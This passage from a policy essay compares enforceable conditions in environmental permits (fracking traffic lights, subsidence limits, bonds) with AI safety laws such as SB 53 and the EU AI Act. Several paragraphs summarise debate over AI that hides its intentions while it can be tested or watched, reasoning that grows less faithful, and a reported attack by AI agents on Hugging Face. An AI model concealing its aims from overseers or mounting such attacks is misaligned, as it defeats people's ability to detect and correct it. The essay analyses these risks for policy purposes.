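| Capable model with published weights | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | about 1% |
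| Published weights, with perfect detection and a prompt response | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10% |

The promise to fix the chatbot removes far more of the harm than the 10% in the starting example for a mine, but only while the fault is obvious and cheap to remove. If the fault is that the model makes people dependent on it, few users might report the problem, and the dependence might bring in money. In that case the promise removes about 6% of the harm. The developer hosts the model and could switch it off in an afternoon, but that doesn't make a correction likely.

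Better monitoring hardly helps once a model's weights are published, because even a developer that noticed everything and responded at once would remove only a tenth of the harm. Publication does help oversight in one way, by letting outside researchers examine the model without asking the developer. They may well find faults that the developer missed or kept quiet about, but they can't recall the copies either.

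A developer therefore has to gather the evidence for publishing a model's weights before it publishes them. It could run the same model on its own computers for some months, watch for misuse, and publish only if the results were good. That would come closer to meeting the condition New Zealand's Supreme Court endorsed for salmon farms, that the operator can remedy the effects before they become irreversible. The trial would not show what people might do with a retrained copy, so testers would have to test for that separately.

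Publishing a model's weights can also increase the harm it does before any correction. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's computers and less than 1 for a model with restricted access. It can be more than 1 for published weights, because people can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safety features and build it into automated tools. They acknowledge that their evidence is weakest on this point. If publication doubled the harm and the promise removed about 1% of it, the remaining harm would be nearly twice that of the hosted model with no correction.

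### Failures that may allow no second try

All of these numbers depend on somebody still being able to respond after the failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that nobody could if the failure involved superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, which includes *Resources for Chapter 10*, they argue that developers can safely test an AI only before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, but need to know how it will behave afterwards. They compare this to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he can be trusted with a country. He may behave well because the townspeople can still throw him out, so developers would learn little from such a trial about what he would do with an army.

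For a failure of this kind, *R* is zero, so the promise to adjust is worthless no matter how good the monitoring is. Hanson's objection to adaptive management for coal seam gas rested on the same logic, though much less was at stake.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, disagrees in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He argues that AI improves continuously, so developers have "more than one chance to get it right". If they fail, he thinks it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all". He expects increasingly large accidents long before any system could take over, and thinks they would show which safety methods stop working as models improve. In the discussion under his post, he adapts the story of the dictator. In his version, many such colleagues work as interns, then managers, then mayors, and every one of them has to hide his intentions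 perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, which Barak considers very unlikely.

One commenter replied that nobody can convincingly fake an opportunity for an AI to take over, so the final test of any monitoring method comes when a mistake can no longer be corrected. Another commenter's objection is harder for Barak to answer. If models learn to hide their intentions reliably well before they can take over, researchers will be able to study only the models that hide them badly, and those may be misleading examples.

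Barak is probably right that smaller failures will come first, since some already have, including the attack on Hugging Face. But a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and at Muskrat Falls the government had written warnings and still missed the deadline. Barak's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares therefore depends heavily on *A*, the number that competition between developers is most likely to lower. It also depends on somebody noticing the warnings, and Pachocki reports that models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence of what they are doing.

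OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks may be unacceptable even given its benefits, but recognizing such a model in time is hard. Kolt and colleagues suggest asking how quickly the harm could spread. Extra safeguards usually add a roughly steady burden, whereas the harm from a failure that cascades through connected systems can multiply as an epidemic does, so responding late may do orders of magnitude more damage than responding early. They conclude that regulators may sometimes have to act on interim test results instead of waiting for complete ones.

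### What waiting costs

Holding back an AI model loses information that holding back a mine does not. Hydrologists can measure groundwater for another five years before anyone digs, but some of a model's faults may appear only in public use, as OpenAI argues. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests but did much worse in hospitals. This example supports testing in real conditions more than full release, because a hospital can run such a tool in the background and compare its predictions with patients' outcomes before any doctor relies on it.

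Delaying a release also deprives people of the good the model would have done. Suppose a two-month trial would cost users $20 million in lost benefits. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious fault, which would do $300 million of damage if nobody corrected it, and the trial would catch the fault. For the chatbot with an obvious fault, correction after release removes 58% of the damage, so the expected damage from releasing now is 10% of $126 million, or about $12.6 million. That is less than the trial would cost, so the developer should release the model. For the model with published weights, correction removes only about 1% of the damage. The expected damage is then almost $30 million, and the developer should wait.

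The fault is as likely and as damaging in both cases, so the delay here is justified for the model with published weights only because the developer can't take it back. The trial also has to test for the right problem, which OpenAI's small trial of the April update to GPT-4o did not do.

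## Making promises to adjust binding in environmental permits

A regulator has the most leverage just before it grants a permit. The company has spent little and wants an answer, so it may accept conditions it would fight once its mine was open. A permit writer would probably start with thresholds, which are easy to write down, and refuse the permit only if nothing else could prevent the harm in time.

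### Thresholds with automatic actions

*Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011) examines eight plans in which American agencies had set thresholds, or triggers, for managing wildlife and public land. Under Montana's wolf plan, for example, the state would allow hunting and trapping only while it had at least fifteen breeding pairs.

Most of the plans left agencies more discretion. At the Pinedale Anticline, a gas field in Wyoming, the Bureau of Land Management had to respond if the number of mule deer fell by 15% compared with a reference area. The three largest gas companies put up $36 million for monitoring and mitigation. By late 2010 the herd was less than half the size estimated in 2001, so the threshold had certainly been useful as an alarm. But the Bureau only had to choose a response from a list that ranged from improving habitat elsewhere to voluntary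 suspension of leases. A hunting and conservation group complained that the companies had designed the list and that drilling would change only if the companies agreed.

In a journal article with the same title (2012), Nie and Schultz concluded that such commitments were hard to enforce in all three cases they studied closely. How hard depended on which laws applied and how precisely the agency had written the plan. They still favour triggers, because a trigger at least fixes when someone has to review the plan. They also note that agencies can choose to make these commitments binding.

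### The traffic light at Preston New Road

England tried a much stricter rule for fracking, in which a company pumps fluid into shale at high pressure to crack it and release gas. In 2011 fracking near Blackpool set off earthquakes, the largest of magnitude 2.3. The government responded with a "traffic light" system, which set in advance the magnitude at which a company had to act. If a tremor reached 0.5, far too weak for people to feel, the company had to stop pumping, reduce the pressure, check the well and wait 18 hours. It also needed the regulator's approval to resume.

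Cuadrilla began fracking at Preston New Road, also near Blackpool, in October 2018. *Red-light thresholds for induced seismicity in the UK* (Schultz, Baptie and colleagues, 2023) reports that six tremors at Cuadrilla's first well crossed the limit. The rule worked as written. On 14 December, for example, Cuadrilla stopped pumping after a magnitude 0.9 tremor, according to the Oil and Gas Authority's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road update*.

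In February 2019, Cuadrilla asked for a review of the limit, which it said was too strict for it to frack the shale properly. The regulator commissioned scientists to analyse the data from the first well but stated in its *Onshore update PNR data release* that this was "not a review of the traffic light system". The limit stayed at 0.5, whereas many of the thresholds described earlier were not upheld even under much less pressure.

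Cuadrilla fracked a second well from 15 to 23 August 2019. The strongest tremor during pumping measured 0.0, too weak to set off the red light, according to DrillOrDrop's *Tremors continue as data shows strongest seismicity followed Cuadrilla's final frack* (2019). On 26 August, more than 72 hours after pumping ended, a magnitude 2.9 earthquake struck. Each whole step on the scale means ten times as much ground movement, so this earthquake moved the ground about 250 times as much as a tremor at the red-light limit. The British Geological Survey's *Induced seismicity update at Preston New Road, Lancashire* (2019) rated its intensity as "slightly damaging".

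The traffic light system could only halt pumping, which had already stopped. The regulator used its wider powers to suspend the work after Cuadrilla had completed 7 of 47 planned stages. The business secretary, Andrea Leadsom (2019), told Parliament that Cuadrilla had considered an earthquake of this size "highly unlikely" in its own plan. On 2 November the government announced a moratorium because the regulator could not predict how likely or how large such earthquakes would be (UK government, *Government ends support for fracking*). Cuadrilla argued in December 2020 that new studies justified reconsidering the moratorium, but the government kept it (DrillOrDrop, *Fracking earthquakes are unpredictable and some will damage buildings*, 2020).

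Verdon and Bommer (2020), in *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue?*, studied fracking earthquakes around the world and found that in a quarter of their cases the tremors grew stronger after pumping had stopped. They advise regulators to set the limit as much as two units below the magnitude they want to avoid. A limit of 0.5 would then protect against earthquakes of up to about 2.5, so even that very cautious limit left too little margin at Preston New Road.

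A permit therefore needs both thresholds and a general power to suspend work. Without that power, the regulator could have done little on 26 August, because the company had obeyed the rules.

### The "hand on the tap" in the Wadden Sea

The Netherlands uses a threshold for a slower kind of damage. Since 2007 the gas company NAM has drilled from the coast into fields under the Wadden Sea, where large numbers of migrating birds feed on the tidal flats. Removing gas makes the seabed sink. The tides bring in sand and silt, but if the seabed sinks faster than this sediment can fill the hollow, the flats will gradually end up permanently under water.

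The rule is that sinking and sea-level rise together may not outpace the sand and silt. The government put that limit at 5 millimetres a year in one tidal basin and 6 in another. The amount left for gas extraction is:

permitted sinking = rate at which the basin can fill − rate of sea-level rise

If the sea rises by 2 millimetres a year, the first basin has room for 3 millimetres a year of subsidence from gas extraction. If the rise speeds up to 4 millimetres, there is room for only 1, and NAM must produce less gas. NAM's limit tightens as the outlook worsens, whereas Bravus's groundwater thresholds at the Carmichael mine loosened.

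NAM measures how much the ground sinks, and the state mining inspectorate checks its figures. An independent audit committee also reviews the monitoring every year, and it has not found damage to wildlife that it could attribute to gas extraction. Critics such as the Wadden Society, a Dutch conservation group, are not reassured. Stopping production works slowly, because the ground keeps sinking for years afterward. An average for a whole basin can also hide a deeper hollow in the middle, and bird numbers vary so much that moderate harm would be hard to detect.

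The sinking has stayed within the limit, so the rule has not yet been tested in the hardest case, where a minister would have to order NAM to close a field that is still profitable.

### When the threshold itself is wrong

The best argument against automatic thresholds is that someone has to choose them before anyone understands the system. *Decision-making triggers, adaptive management, and natural resources law and planning* (2012) calls this the most difficult question about them. At a geothermal project in Basel, Switzerland, early tremors suggested that people would soon feel stronger ones, but the traffic light system failed to anticipate them. *Validating induced seismicity forecast models* (2016) attributes the failure to limits that experts set largely by judgment, and recommends a system that updates its forecast as data come in.

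A limit can also be too strict. Schultz and colleagues simulated earthquakes across the UK and concluded that fracking should stop at magnitudes between 1.2 and 2.5, depending mostly on how many people live nearby. These limits are all looser than the limit of 0.5. Schultz and colleagues used the Preston New Road earthquakes to estimate how much risk the public would tolerate, so someone who thinks people should tolerate less risk would choose a lower limit.

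Strict limits can also make learning harder. An operator that has to stop at the first bad reading can't make the large, informative changes that Walters wanted. Cuadrilla, for example, never found out how much gas a fully fracked well would produce.

The permit writer can reduce these problems by fixing the action firmly and allowing the number to change. A rough rule for choosing the number is to stop when:

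chance of serious harm × damage that stopping would prevent > cost of stopping

If a pause costs $1 million and could prevent $100 million of damage, it is worth pausing even at a 1% chance of that damage. Most of these pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary, and the operator will complain, but that doesn't mean the limit is wrong.

The permit should also specify who may change the limit. The Plum Creek Timber Company's conservation plan let the company and the wildlife agencies strengthen or relax some thresholds by agreement, which the company called a "two-way street". A safer arrangement would let the regulator tighten a limit at once but loosen it only after an independent review and public comment. This would have slowed Cuadrilla's request without ruling it out.

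### Permits that expire or open in stages

If the Muskrat Falls permit had barred flooding until the government decided whether to cap the wetlands, the government's delay would have held up the reservoir instead of ruling out the capping. Nalcor would then have had a strong reason to keep pressing for a decision.

A permit can make stopping the default by expiring on a fixed date or by allowing the work to proceed only in stages. An expiry date alone is often a weak limit. In the United States, permits to discharge waste into rivers last no more than five years, but if the company applies for renewal on time and the regulator falls behind, the old permit usually stays in force. The permit writer therefore has to state that work stops unless the next period has been approved.

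The main drawback of permits that expire is uncertainty. A bank won't lend $1 billion for a mine that may have to close in five years, and once the company has built the mine, the regulator will have good reasons to renew its permit. Approving a project in stages avoids some of these problems if each stage is small enough to pay for itself. Stages are especially useful when the most dangerous part comes late, as with underground mining at Carmichael, because the regulator can withhold approval for that part before the company has spent money on it.

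At Pinedale the Bureau kept some leases closed for at least five years. It would then consider opening them once the companies had restored a similar area of wildlife habitat in the core of the field. This gave the companies a reason to restore land quickly. Some in the oil industry objected that holding back land could infringe existing leases, so a regulator does better to write the staged opening into a lease before selling it. The condition was also weak because the Bureau promised only to "consider" opening the land and did not say how it would decide.

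### Bonds

In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), the economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed that a company deposit a bond before it starts work, large enough to cover the worst damage that experts think plausible. The company would get money back, with interest, as it showed that the damage would be smaller. If damage occurred, the regulator would use the bond to repair it or compensate the victims.

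This makes the company pay for uncertainty. Unlike the "No Surprises" rule, it also gives the company a reason to do research, which is how it gets its money back. The company may still slant the research, so somebody else has to check it.

Take the earlier example of the company that would rather run a 60% risk of a $5 million fine than close its mine for six months at a cost of $60 million. Now suppose that it would also forfeit a bond whenever it had to pay the fine. It will close the mine if:

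0.6 × (bond + $5 million) > $60 million

The bond must therefore be more than $95 million. If the permit makes forfeiture nearly automatic, raising its chance to 90%, a bond of about $62 million is enough. A clear threshold allows a smaller bond because the company has less chance of arguing its way out of forfeiture.

A bond is expensive even if nothing goes wrong. If a bank charges 2% a year to guarantee $95 million, the company pays $1.9 million a year, and a small company may not find a bank willing to provide the guarantee. Regulators have often responded by asking for too little. Alberta's auditor general reported in 2015 that the province held about $1.6 billion in security against an estimated $20.8 billion in cleanup costs for its oil sands and coal mines, less than 8%. The province counted the bitumen still in the ground as an asset and postponed most of the payments until a mine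 neared the end of its life, when the company would have the least left to lose.

American regulators have done no better with oil and gas wells on federal land. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2019 that the Bureau of Land Management held bonds averaging $2,122 per well, while cleaning up a well cost between about $20,000 and $145,000. Bonds that small give owners a reason to abandon exhausted wells rather than clean them up.

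Before it allowed fracking, the UK required an independent analysis of whether the company could afford to meet its obligations. The analysis is cheaper than a bond, but a company that is solvent when it gets its permit may be bankrupt by the time the damage appears. A bond is safer because the regulator already has the money. But even a large bond can't restore a spring that has permanently dried up, and a company that expects to earn more than the bond may choose to do the damage and forfeit it.

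### Monitoring that the operator cannot cut

None of these conditions works unless somebody reports bad readings. Nie and Schultz recommend deciding at the outset who will design the monitoring, carry it out, interpret it and pay for it. It is safest for the regulator to choose the monitor and for the company to pay the whole cost into a trust before construction. The monitor should publish the data as soon as the company receives them, so the company has no time to negotiate over what they mean.

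Paying in advance is affordable for a large mine. If monitoring costs $2 million a year for 30 years and the trust earns 3% above inflation, the company must pay in about $39 million at the start. After that, a bad year for the company or a new government's budget can't stop the monitoring. The state wolf plans had no such protection, and critics doubted that Montana and Idaho would keep paying for them after most of the federal money stopped.

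Independent monitoring also has drawbacks. An outside monitor knows less about the site than the company does, and Alberta's separate monitoring agency lasted only two years. A trust would have protected that agency's budget but not its relations with the federal government.

### Letting outsiders sue

Letting outsiders sue helps when the regulator doesn't want to act. The US Clean Water Act, for example, lets citizens sue a company for violating its discharge permit if they first give 60 days' notice. A court can decide such a case fairly easily when the permit sets a numeric limit and a deadline.

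Where the law is less clear, people can spend years establishing their right to sue. The Wangan and Jagalingou custodians were still waiting for a trial more than two years after they asked Queensland to halt mining at Carmichael. Lawsuits are also expensive for everyone, and some opponents will use them to block a project they dislike, regardless of the monitoring results.

### Craig and Ruhl's model law

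Craig and Ruhl (2014) drafted a model law in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* that is meant to give agencies room to adjust without letting them drift into AM-lite. An agency that chose adaptive management would first have to show that the approach suited the problem. It would then write a plan with goals, indicators to monitor and "abort indicators", meaning results so bad that the agency must end the plan and write a new one. A plan would normally last no more than five years.

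The agency would publish its data at least every six months and report on its progress every year. If it was more than two months late, anyone could sue to get the information. Anyone could also ask a court to end the plan if the results had reached the abort indicators, but they would need "clear and convincing evidence" and generally could not recover their legal costs. In return, courts would not interfere with the agency's other adjustments while the plan ran. The plan would also be exempt from most other laws, including the Endangered Species Act, unless the legislature said otherwise.

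One of the model law's best features is that an agency choosing adaptive management for itself must find that the effects will be observable within ten years. That would exclude Kearl's end pit lakes and a good deal of groundwater pumping.

In *Craig and Ruhl's Model Adaptive Management Procedures Act* (2014), Biber replied that agencies like freedom and would be tempted to propose "sham" adaptive management to get it. He suggested that the test for whether an agency had abandoned its plan was so lenient that an agency with a plan to control non-native fish might meet it by sending one employee out with a net for five minutes. He also argued that an agency could write a plan that allowed an endangered species to die out, because the Endangered Species Act would not apply to the plan.

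Biber proposed several changes:

- Other environmental laws would apply to the detailed plan. If that was too burdensome, the legislature could drop them from the earlier and vaguer decision to use adaptive management.
- At least every six years, the agency would have to show again that adaptive management was the right choice. Under Craig and Ruhl's version it had to justify stopping.
- An outside body of experts could review proposed plans and complaints about existing ones, so that judges would not have to rely on the agency's word.
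- The agency would have to find that its plan posed no significant risk of major, irreversible damage.

Biber is more convincing on the exemption from other laws. Craig and Ruhl offered it as a reward for careful planning, but the agencies most eager to avoid those laws may be those that most need them. He calls using an outside reviewer his most tentative idea, and finding one has become harder in the United States. His first candidate for the role was the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which had a staff of 24 in 2012 and has since withdrawn its assessment regulations.

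Neither version would be enough for a mine. Ending an agency's plan doesn't by itself oblige a company to stop digging, so the permit would still need its own thresholds and required actions.

### When to refuse

Biber's requirement about irreversible damage points to cases in which no condition will help. A threshold can protect something only if:

time between the alarm and irreversible harm > time to confirm it + time to act + time the harm keeps growing afterwards

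Suppose that a monitoring well sets off an alarm in year 10 of mining, and that the springs nearby would dry up permanently in year 25. Regulators would have 15 years to save the springs but would need 22: one to confirm the result, one to stop the pumping, and 20 more for the groundwater to stop falling. The springs would be lost even if everyone kept their promises. A bond would not save them, and better monitoring would help only if it set off the alarm at least seven years earlier.

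If a smaller or more distant mine would also destroy the springs, the regulator should refuse the project or, if the law allows, approve it while stating openly that it will destroy them.

Refusing a permit can also be a mistake. If the springs turn out to draw on a different aquifer, people will have lost the jobs and the coal revenue for nothing. England's moratorium allows for such mistakes, because the government said it would reconsider given "compelling new evidence". The industry has to supply that evidence before it can frack again, whereas under the traffic light system Cuadrilla could frack and learn from the earthquakes it caused. But some of the evidence is harder to get while fracking is banned.

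### Rewriting a vague clause

The Plum Creek plan, which covered about 1.6 million acres of forest in Montana, Idaho and Washington, shows that a clause can contain a precise number and still require very little. Logging beside a stream removes shade and warms the water, which can harm trout and salmon. If the monitored streams warmed by a statistically significant 1.0°C, the company had to "revise or create riparian prescription enhancements", meaning change its rules for logging near streams, drawing on an earlier evaluation.

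The company pooled the temperatures from all its measured sites, so one badly overheated stream could go unnoticed in the average. The Pacific Rivers Council, an environmental group, also objected that scientists would have to prove a trend from a small amount of noisy data before anyone acted.

A binding version might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

- **Measure.** The Fish and Wildlife Service's monitor shall record the water temperature every hour from June to September at each site on the attached map, and at nearby streams where nobody is logging.
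- **Threshold.** The threshold is crossed when the highest weekly average at any site has risen by 0.5°C more since logging began than it has at the unlogged streams.
- **Deadline.** The monitor shall publish the result within seven days. The company shall begin the required action within 48 hours of publication.
- **Action.** The company shall stop felling within 50 metres of that stream and its tributaries, and shall replant the cleared banks by the following 30 April. It may start felling there again only after two summers in a row below the threshold.
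- **Payer.** The company shall pay for the monitoring each January, in advance, and shall lodge a bond of $2 million. If it misses a deadline, the Service shall use the bond to replant the banks.
- **Enforcer.** If the company does not stop, its permission to log in that watershed ends until the Service restores it in writing. Any citizen may ask a court to enforce this clause.
- **Changes.** The Service may lower the threshold immediately. It may raise it only after an independent review and public comment.

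Comparing logged streams with unlogged ones keeps a hot summer from stopping work everywhere. A permit can't create a citizen's right to sue, so that right must come from a statute such as the Endangered Species Act, which already lets people sue over some violations.

The lower threshold will cause some false alarms, and the company may lose two seasons of logging beside a stream that was never in danger. But newly planted trees take years to shade the water, so if the company waited for a proven rise of 1.0°C, the fish would remain in warmer water until the trees grew.

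## Making AI release promises binding

Most AI developers don't need a permit that a regulator could attach such conditions to, so for years outsiders had few ways to hold them to promises about how they would release models. In January 2026, California began requiring the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and similar laws will take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Developers still decide most of what goes into their frameworks.

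### What the laws require

California's SB 53 (2025) applies most strictly to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few ways, such as a cyberattack without human supervision. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, but the law does not specify where to set them or what must happen when a model crosses one.

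The developer may rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer for violating its framework, though safety staff who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue over the retaliation. The law does not let the state order a developer to withdraw a model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same rules on frameworks. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, it also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which must be renewed every two years. The statement mainly covers the company's ownership and contact details rather than the safety of its models, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A developer that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day,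 plus any fees it owes, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also covers safety frameworks, which the Act doesn't mention. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. A signatory must follow its framework and send the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of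 any update. It must also set its own acceptable level of risk, which the AI Office can question, and hold back, restrict or withdraw a model when necessary to stay within that level.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. None of the three American state laws gives an authority a comparable power over an unsafe model.

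Consumer law is older and broader. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive their customers, whether or not the deception concerns a catastrophe. But a company that sincerely promises to pause and openly changes its mind two years later has probably not deceived anyone.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | US consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
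| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | Yes |
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code | No, but it may not mislead people about it |
| May it rewrite the framework? | Yes, with reasons within 30 days | Yes, with reasons within 30 days | Yes, but it must explain the change to the AI Office and still comply with the Act | Yes |
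| What must it report? | Risks of each new model by release; risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | A safety report on each new model, normally by release | Usually nothing |
| How soon must it report an incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | No general rule |
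| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Varies; $2,500 per violation under California's main statute |
| Who can enforce it? | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission | FTC and state attorneys general; in many states, also consumers |
| Can the authority order a withdrawal? | No | Not for an unsafe model | Yes | Not directly, though FTC settlements have made companies delete models |

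### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no penalties under SB 53 or fines on model developers under the AI Act appear to have become public. New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce yet.

SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident probably explains why. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone is hurt or that a catastrophic risk causes damage. The fourth requires that a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A bill analysis from the California Legislature shows that lawmakers had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Under the law's definition, a developer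 may not have to report a near miss, although near misses are the best chance to learn before anyone is hurt.

OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Carnegie Endowment study *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to work on.

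An earlier dispute was over the meaning of OpenAI's framework. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without all the safeguards the framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards applied only to a model that could also work alone for long periods. Whoever was right, a developer that has to follow its own framework benefits from any vagueness in it.

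State attorneys general have used consumer law more. The eight suits they filed against OpenAI in October may show whether a general claim that a product is safe is specific enough for a court to find it false.

### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

The White House wants a single national standard and has tried for a year to override state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a statute overriding them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the attempts. In December 2025, an executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the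 president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. SB 53 remains in force, but pressure can change a state law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had decided the suits against the original.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws cover. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep any state law more protective than the federal one. Her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's activities by emergency order when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

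In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far. But he thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would displace so many state laws.

### The document the law binds

Someone who wants to know what Anthropic has promised will probably read its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, as Williams and Freund mention in a footnote. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so Anthropic could break a promise in its scaling policy without violating that requirement.

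The scaling policy and the compliance framework also cover different risks. Version 3.0 of the scaling policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. SB 53 counts help with a nuclear weapon and some cyberattacks as catastrophic risks, so the compliance framework has to address them even though the better-known scaling policy does not.

A second, broader rule in SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever the statements appear. If Anthropic said in its scaling policy that a safeguard was running, knowing it was not, the Attorney General could sue. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect a company that had failed to notice its statement was wrong.

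A developer has a good reason to keep two documents. If it could be sued over every sentence, it would write fewer and vaguer ones, as Justice Scalia warned about land-use plans. A voluntary policy lets it set goals it might miss. But readers need to know which promises are legally binding, and the developer could easily mark them in the voluntary policy.

Even a single document would not have preserved Anthropic's promise to pause, because SB 53 would have required the company only to publish its new policy and its reasons, and it published both together.

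### What a penalty costs a developer

A large developer under SB 53 earns more than $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 18 hours of revenue. As with a mine, a penalty is enough only if its size times the chance of having to pay it exceeds the cost of the correction.

An imaginary developer with revenue of $20 billion finds that a safeguard its framework requires does not work. Fixing it would delay a new model by 60 days, which would cost $300 million. If the developer releases the model without the fix, there is a 60% chance that an authority penalizes it.

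| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.6 million |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | $1.8 million |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill), one violation lasting 60 days | $60 million | $36 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $360 million |

Only the European fine is large enough to outweigh the cost of delaying the release, and only if the Commission imposes close to the maximum. At 1% of turnover, the expected fine would be $120 million, and the developer would save money by releasing the model. California could in principle penalize several violations, but it would need about 500 to match the cost of the delay.

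The first version of New York's law set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. An amendment divided both by ten, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. At a 60% chance, even a $30 million penalty would not have changed the imaginary developer's decision.

A lawsuit by an attorney general could also damage a developer's reputation and drive away customers and staff, and it may worry investors more than the fine does. This makes SB 53 more useful than the size of its fines suggests, especially for enforcing cheap duties such as publishing a report on time. It is much less likely to make a company give up two months of sales.

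### What lawmakers could add

SB 53 was a compromise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic as a supporter, while several technology and business groups opposed the bill or wanted changes. Bailey (2026), in *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and see its main purpose as producing evidence for the later laws they expect. The environmental cases suggest several provisions for those laws.

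A law could require every framework to name a measurable result that automatically and immediately restricts access to a model. The result need not measure danger. For example, users could lose access to a model's riskiest capabilities whenever a required safeguard has gone 30 days without passing a test. Under this rule, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers could have lasted about a month, if the tests were good enough to find it. An authority would still need a general power to suspend a model because, as at Preston New Road, the worst event may happen while the developer is following every rule.

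A developer could open a model to a few hundred vetted organizations and widen access only after a good result. The wider access would end after six months unless an outside reviewer renewed it. As with an expiring permit, delay would then hurt the developer, giving it a strong reason to send the reviewer its data promptly. New York already makes developers renew a filing every two years and could require them to include evidence of safety. None of this works for published weights, because people can keep using their copies, so any trial has to come before publication.

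Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that Illinois requires auditors to have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest, and requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted report. But the audit checks compliance with the law, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. METR's reviews of Anthropic were more valuable because METR could examine the company's risk estimates and disagree with them. Under the Illinois law, developers also hire their own auditors, much as the oil sands companies paid for their own monitoring. It would be safer for the state to choose the auditor and bill the developer.

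Lawmakers could require a developer to give 90 days' public notice before weakening its framework, while letting it strengthen the framework immediately. SB 53 lets a developer explain a change up to 30 days after making it, by which time it may have released a model under the looser rules. Requiring notice would be one of the least burdensome reforms. A developer could still drop a promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, but staff, customers and legislators would have a chance to object while it could still change its mind.

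**Liability and insurance.** A law could make developers pay for certain harms even if nobody proves they were careless, and require them to carry insurance so that victims can collect. An insurer that expects to pay will want to inspect the safeguards, and may charge less if they are good. Unlike a bond, insurance doesn't tie up the full amount in advance. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars, and victims may struggle to prove which model helped a criminal. The RAISE Act doesn't give them a right to sue, and it expressly preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

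### Developers' objections

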